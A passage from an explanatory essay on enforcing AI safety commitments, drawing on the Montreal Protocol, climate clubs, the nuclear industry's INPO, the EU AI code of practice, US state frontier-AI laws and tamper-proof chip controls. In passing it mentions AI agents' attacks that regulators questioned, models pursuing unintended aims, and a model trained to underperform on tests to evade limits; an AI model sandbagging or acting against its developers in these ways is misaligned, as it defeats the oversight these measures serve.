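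Two further rules remove some easy ways to leave. A country that joins the treaty but rejects the limits on one chemical is treated as a non-member for that chemical, so it cannot keep its trading rights by accepting only the easy parts. A non-member can trade normally if the members find that it obeys the limits and reports its figures. A country therefore loses trade for failing to comply, whether or not it has signed. Under a similar rule for AI, Microsoft could have stayed out of the White House Accord without penalty if it had hired an auditor and disclosed the same facts as the signatories.

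Members had their own reasons to enforce the trade bans, because without them factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported from there, undoing the members' cuts. Barrett credits the threat of trade restrictions with deterring free riders, and points out that the Kyoto Protocol had no similar threat. But the ozone treaty was also an easier case. Industrial countries gained so much from banning the chemicals that they would have done so alone, so the trade restrictions were needed mainly to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving.

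Few countries gain by cutting carbon emissions on their own. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled a club of countries that each set a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on all imports from countries outside it. The table shows the choice facing the United States in one example, with a carbon price of $25 a ton and every other high-income country already in the club. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

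| Tariff on outsiders | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States would spend $11.9 billion on cutting emissions if it joined, but it would get most of the benefit of the others' cuts even if it stayed out. With the tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade if it stayed out, and gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders if it joined.

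Members benefit from imposing the penalty tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. They benefit only while the tariff is small, since a high one would cut off too much trade. The gain also shrinks as more countries join and fewer remain outside to pay the tariff.

In the model, no region joined the club without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and with a price of $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved nearly all of them. But with a price of $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 percent, and at medium tariffs so many stayed out that the average global carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. A penalty can therefore support a deeper agreement only until parties would rather pay the penalty than comply.

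Nordhaus assumes that governments have rewritten trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders do not retaliate. A small club would have little leverage and might well face retaliation. He presents the model as an extended example and warns that such a scheme could damage the trading system.

Governments could try something similar with AI by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that reject shared safety rules. This would hurt an outsider more than a 4 percent tariff, but the seller would lose the whole sale. A surcharge of a few percent on chips sold to outsiders would be closer to Nordhaus's design, because the members would collect the money. Neither measure would put much pressure on a country that makes its own chips.

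### Nuclear operators and their insurer

American nuclear operators had a strong reason to police each other, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Within a year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes its record as a surprising success for self-regulation. By his account, each utility had operated in isolation before the accident, but afterwards they saw badly run utilities as a threat to the rest.

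The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's methods when it considered whether oil companies should copy them:

1. About 20 inspectors spend two weeks at each site every two years. Many come from other utilities, but none from the utility under inspection.
2. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which leads to a shutdown.
3. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and reveals every grade. An executive whose site got a 4 has to explain why on the spot.
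4. At the dinner for everyone attending the conference, INPO names and congratulates only the sites with a 1.

The public never sees the grades, but Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own together, can look at them. It charges less for well-run sites and requires its customers to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight. If a utility left INPO, the insurer's board would quickly discuss removing that utility's cover. No utility had left when the commission reported in 2011.

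The other operators have good reason to let the insurer do this, since they share the cost of a careless member's claims. The Price-Anderson Act gives them a further stake in each other's safety. Reddy explains that operators must buy as much private insurance as they can get, and that after a major accident every operator contributes to costs above that amount. If those costs were $10 billion and the owners of 104 reactors shared them equally, they would owe about $96 million per reactor.

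Even so, INPO took years to change the worst plants. Austin (1988), an executive at Philadelphia Electric, sent the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a letter in which INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history of the company's Peach Bottom plant:

- In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence of declining performance and told the chief executive.
- In December 1985, it gave the plant the lowest grade, 5.
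- In October 1986, it found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.
- In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty.
- In September 1987, INPO put the plant back in the lowest category.

Peer review therefore identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown but did not fix it. The insurer had arranged in November 1984 to receive INPO's evaluations of the plant, but that did not fix it either. According to the oil spill commission's report, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to act. In his letter, Pate gives more credit to six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. They went to the NRC after the company's managers failed to respond.

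INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to reopen, and a panel of executives from other utilities criticised its recovery plan. Pate wrote to the company's board that senior management was at fault, and asked the board to show his letter to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. Several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities concluded that INPO had real power, although much of that power depended on the NRC's ability to keep a plant closed.

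AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. There are few of them, and they know more about their technology than any regulator does. One company's incident can also cause trouble for others, as the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of both OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* compares AI industry groups with those in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that such groups can make good use of companies' expertise. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, which large AI companies could easily share, so money is not the main obstacle.

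They lack most of what made INPO hard to leave, however.

| | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop operations | The NRC licenses plants and can close them | The United States has no general licence for AI models |
| Insurance | The operators' own insurer can withdraw cover | Developers have no common insurer and can operate without one |
| Competition | Utilities mostly served separate areas and could share methods | Developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods |
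| Effect of an accident | The public may turn against every plant | A rival may lose public trust or gain the careless company's customers |

Safety also paid for itself more clearly in nuclear power than it does in AI. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites Massachusetts Institute of Technology research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. An INPO executive put the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million. Careful testing may also make AI models more reliable, but a test for dangerous biological knowledge does little to keep a model running.

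New reactor companies are less convinced than utilities that INPO is worth joining. Every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, but by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. INPO developed around large conventional plants, and most of the new companies have never built a reactor. A similar body for AI would have to attract start-ups before they could build dangerous models.

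### The EU code of practice

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to meet the legal requirements of the AI Act. These include publishing a summary of the material they used for training. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice* reports that companies that sign get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. According to Mondaq, companies that don't sign face a more complicated process and perhaps closer scrutiny.

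That was enough to get most large developers to sign. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among the first signatories. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* later listed 29, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The code allowed this kind of selective commitment, which the Montreal Protocol's trade rules were designed to discourage. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

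A company that left the code would lose that easier route but keep its legal duties, which the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the office can evaluate models before release, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

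The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office. For those companies, staying out of the cooperative process led directly to a formal request.

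The other set covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor their models after release. In October the Commission's head of digital policy, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Both had signed the code, which may make it easier to show compliance but did not spare them from questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Euronews, says that the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered about their agents' attacks were insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

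If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the models itself. A fine is probably a more credible threat than a ban, because a ban would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model. The office can also hear from people a private panel might miss. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model.

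### State laws that hold companies to their own rules

Three American states have made safety frameworks compulsory but left developers to write most of the contents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that developers will have 72 hours to report such incidents and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

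These laws make it riskier to break a framework secretly than to weaken it openly. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty for a breach is also small. Gallagher puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Anthropic's yearly revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion when Gallagher wrote, and at that rate the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A state attorney general would risk little by imposing such a fine, but it would do the developer little harm apart from the bad publicity.

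OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 raised the question of who decides what a framework means. It was the first model OpenAI rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

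OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. California's attorney general could ask a court to decide whether a developer has broken its framework, but the suit he filed against OpenAI in November arose from the attack on Hugging Face.

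A company can avoid such disputes by promising less in the document it is legally bound to follow. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher objects that this document defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI divided its commitments in a similar way in May. An auditor in Illinois who checked a company only against a vague framework would probably find that it had complied.

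Dean Ball, a commentator on AI policy, thinks SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical details but does not want to leave them to the companies. In American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could set minimum contents for a framework and update them without a new law. Developers could still revise their promises, but not below that minimum.

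### Promises that wait for rivals

A developer that fears being the only one to keep a promise could make the promise conditional on named rivals joining. Treaties often include such a condition. The Montreal Protocol, for example, could take effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

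In the earlier example of two AI developers, A earned nothing if it tested its models while B did not. A could sign first without that risk if its promise took effect only once B had also signed. Until then, neither would be bound and each would earn 1. After B signed, each would earn 3 as long as both complied.

A condition that the agreement takes effect only if every party joins is less effective in a larger group. In Barrett's five-party example, each party earns 11 if all five cooperate. Under the condition, a party that refuses to join earns nothing. But the other four can still earn 8 each by dropping the condition and going ahead without it, and the party that refused then earns 12. If it expects them to do that, it does better by refusing.

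Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than the minimum they set. He takes this as a sign that the minimum usually helps countries join together and does little to stop free riding.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards is a loose version of conditional entry, since the company decides which competitors are relevant and whether their evidence is strong enough. A stricter version would name the companies and the required tests, and let an outsider certify that everyone had joined. The commitment could also end if one company left, as the fur seal treaty could after a violation. That would protect the remaining companies, but one departure might end the whole scheme.

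Naming rivals also raises antitrust questions. Competitors that agreed to hold back products until all of them had signed might appear to be restricting supply. An agreement to run the same safety test would probably be easier to defend, because each company could still decide when to release its model. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, oil executives similarly wanted assurances that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims. AI developers could reduce the risk by making their promises separately to a government, or by asking it to approve the terms first. A legislature could avoid it by making the tests compulsory for all developers from the same date.

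### Chips that enforce a rule

Every penalty discussed so far depends on somebody deciding to impose it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes equipment that would enforce a promise automatically. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checks the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret keys it uses to prove what the chip has done. Its owners could also set it to destroy the chip.

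The processor could prove that a developer had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block work that broke an agreed rule. If the 50,000 chips in the earlier example enforced a limit of 10²⁶ operations, they would stop after about 78 of the 90 days.

Two governments could use such chips to guarantee a temporary pause in training larger models. The rule could last a year, say, and require both governments' approval to change before then. A government that tried to leave early without the other's approval would lose the use of its chips for larger training runs, and the other would not have to act against it.

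Much of this did not exist when Petrie and colleagues wrote. Chipmakers already sold processors that could protect confidential data, but these did not yet support work spread across many chips. The case would have to withstand attacks by engineers working for a hostile government, and rival countries would have to trust the factories that made it. Limits on computing power would be simpler to enforce than limits on dangerous abilities, because a developer might train a model to do badly on tests. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version is feasible, but expected that early versions might have to compromise on security and enforce only simpler rules.

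The rules would also cover only chips fitted with the device. A developer with a large stock of older chips could sign the agreement and still train a secret model on them. Governments would need reliable records of existing chips before they could rely on the new ones.

### Whether pledges lead to law

Voluntary commitments have already influenced AI legislation. Developers first adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and the three state laws now make them a legal duty. Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the White House commitments, government testing, the EU code and the three state laws as building blocks for a national law. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). A company that already publishes a framework has some reason to want its competitors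 to do the same.

The pledges also influenced what the laws require. Gallagher argues that legislators could pass the laws only by building on the industry's existing approach, which left companies to write their own rules and judge whether they had followed them. Without the pledges, legislators might have passed stricter laws or none at all.

There is also evidence that voluntary schemes can delay law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling gives two examples. American power companies opposed rules on toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency backed away from regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's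 chairman ended it four years later, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

The commission picked these cases as warnings, so they do not show how often voluntary schemes delay law. An important difference from nuclear power is that the other two regulators had left the companies largely to themselves, while the NRC kept its own inspectors and its power to close plants as INPO did its work. That arrangement may be weakening. Camacho reports that the NRC's chairman has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, at a time when many new reactor companies have not joined INPO.

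In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three later proposals in Congress that would instead create a federal regulator and leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by early December. If Congress overrode the state laws and relied on the Accord, a developer that broke its own framework would no longer risk even the small fines that California can now impose.
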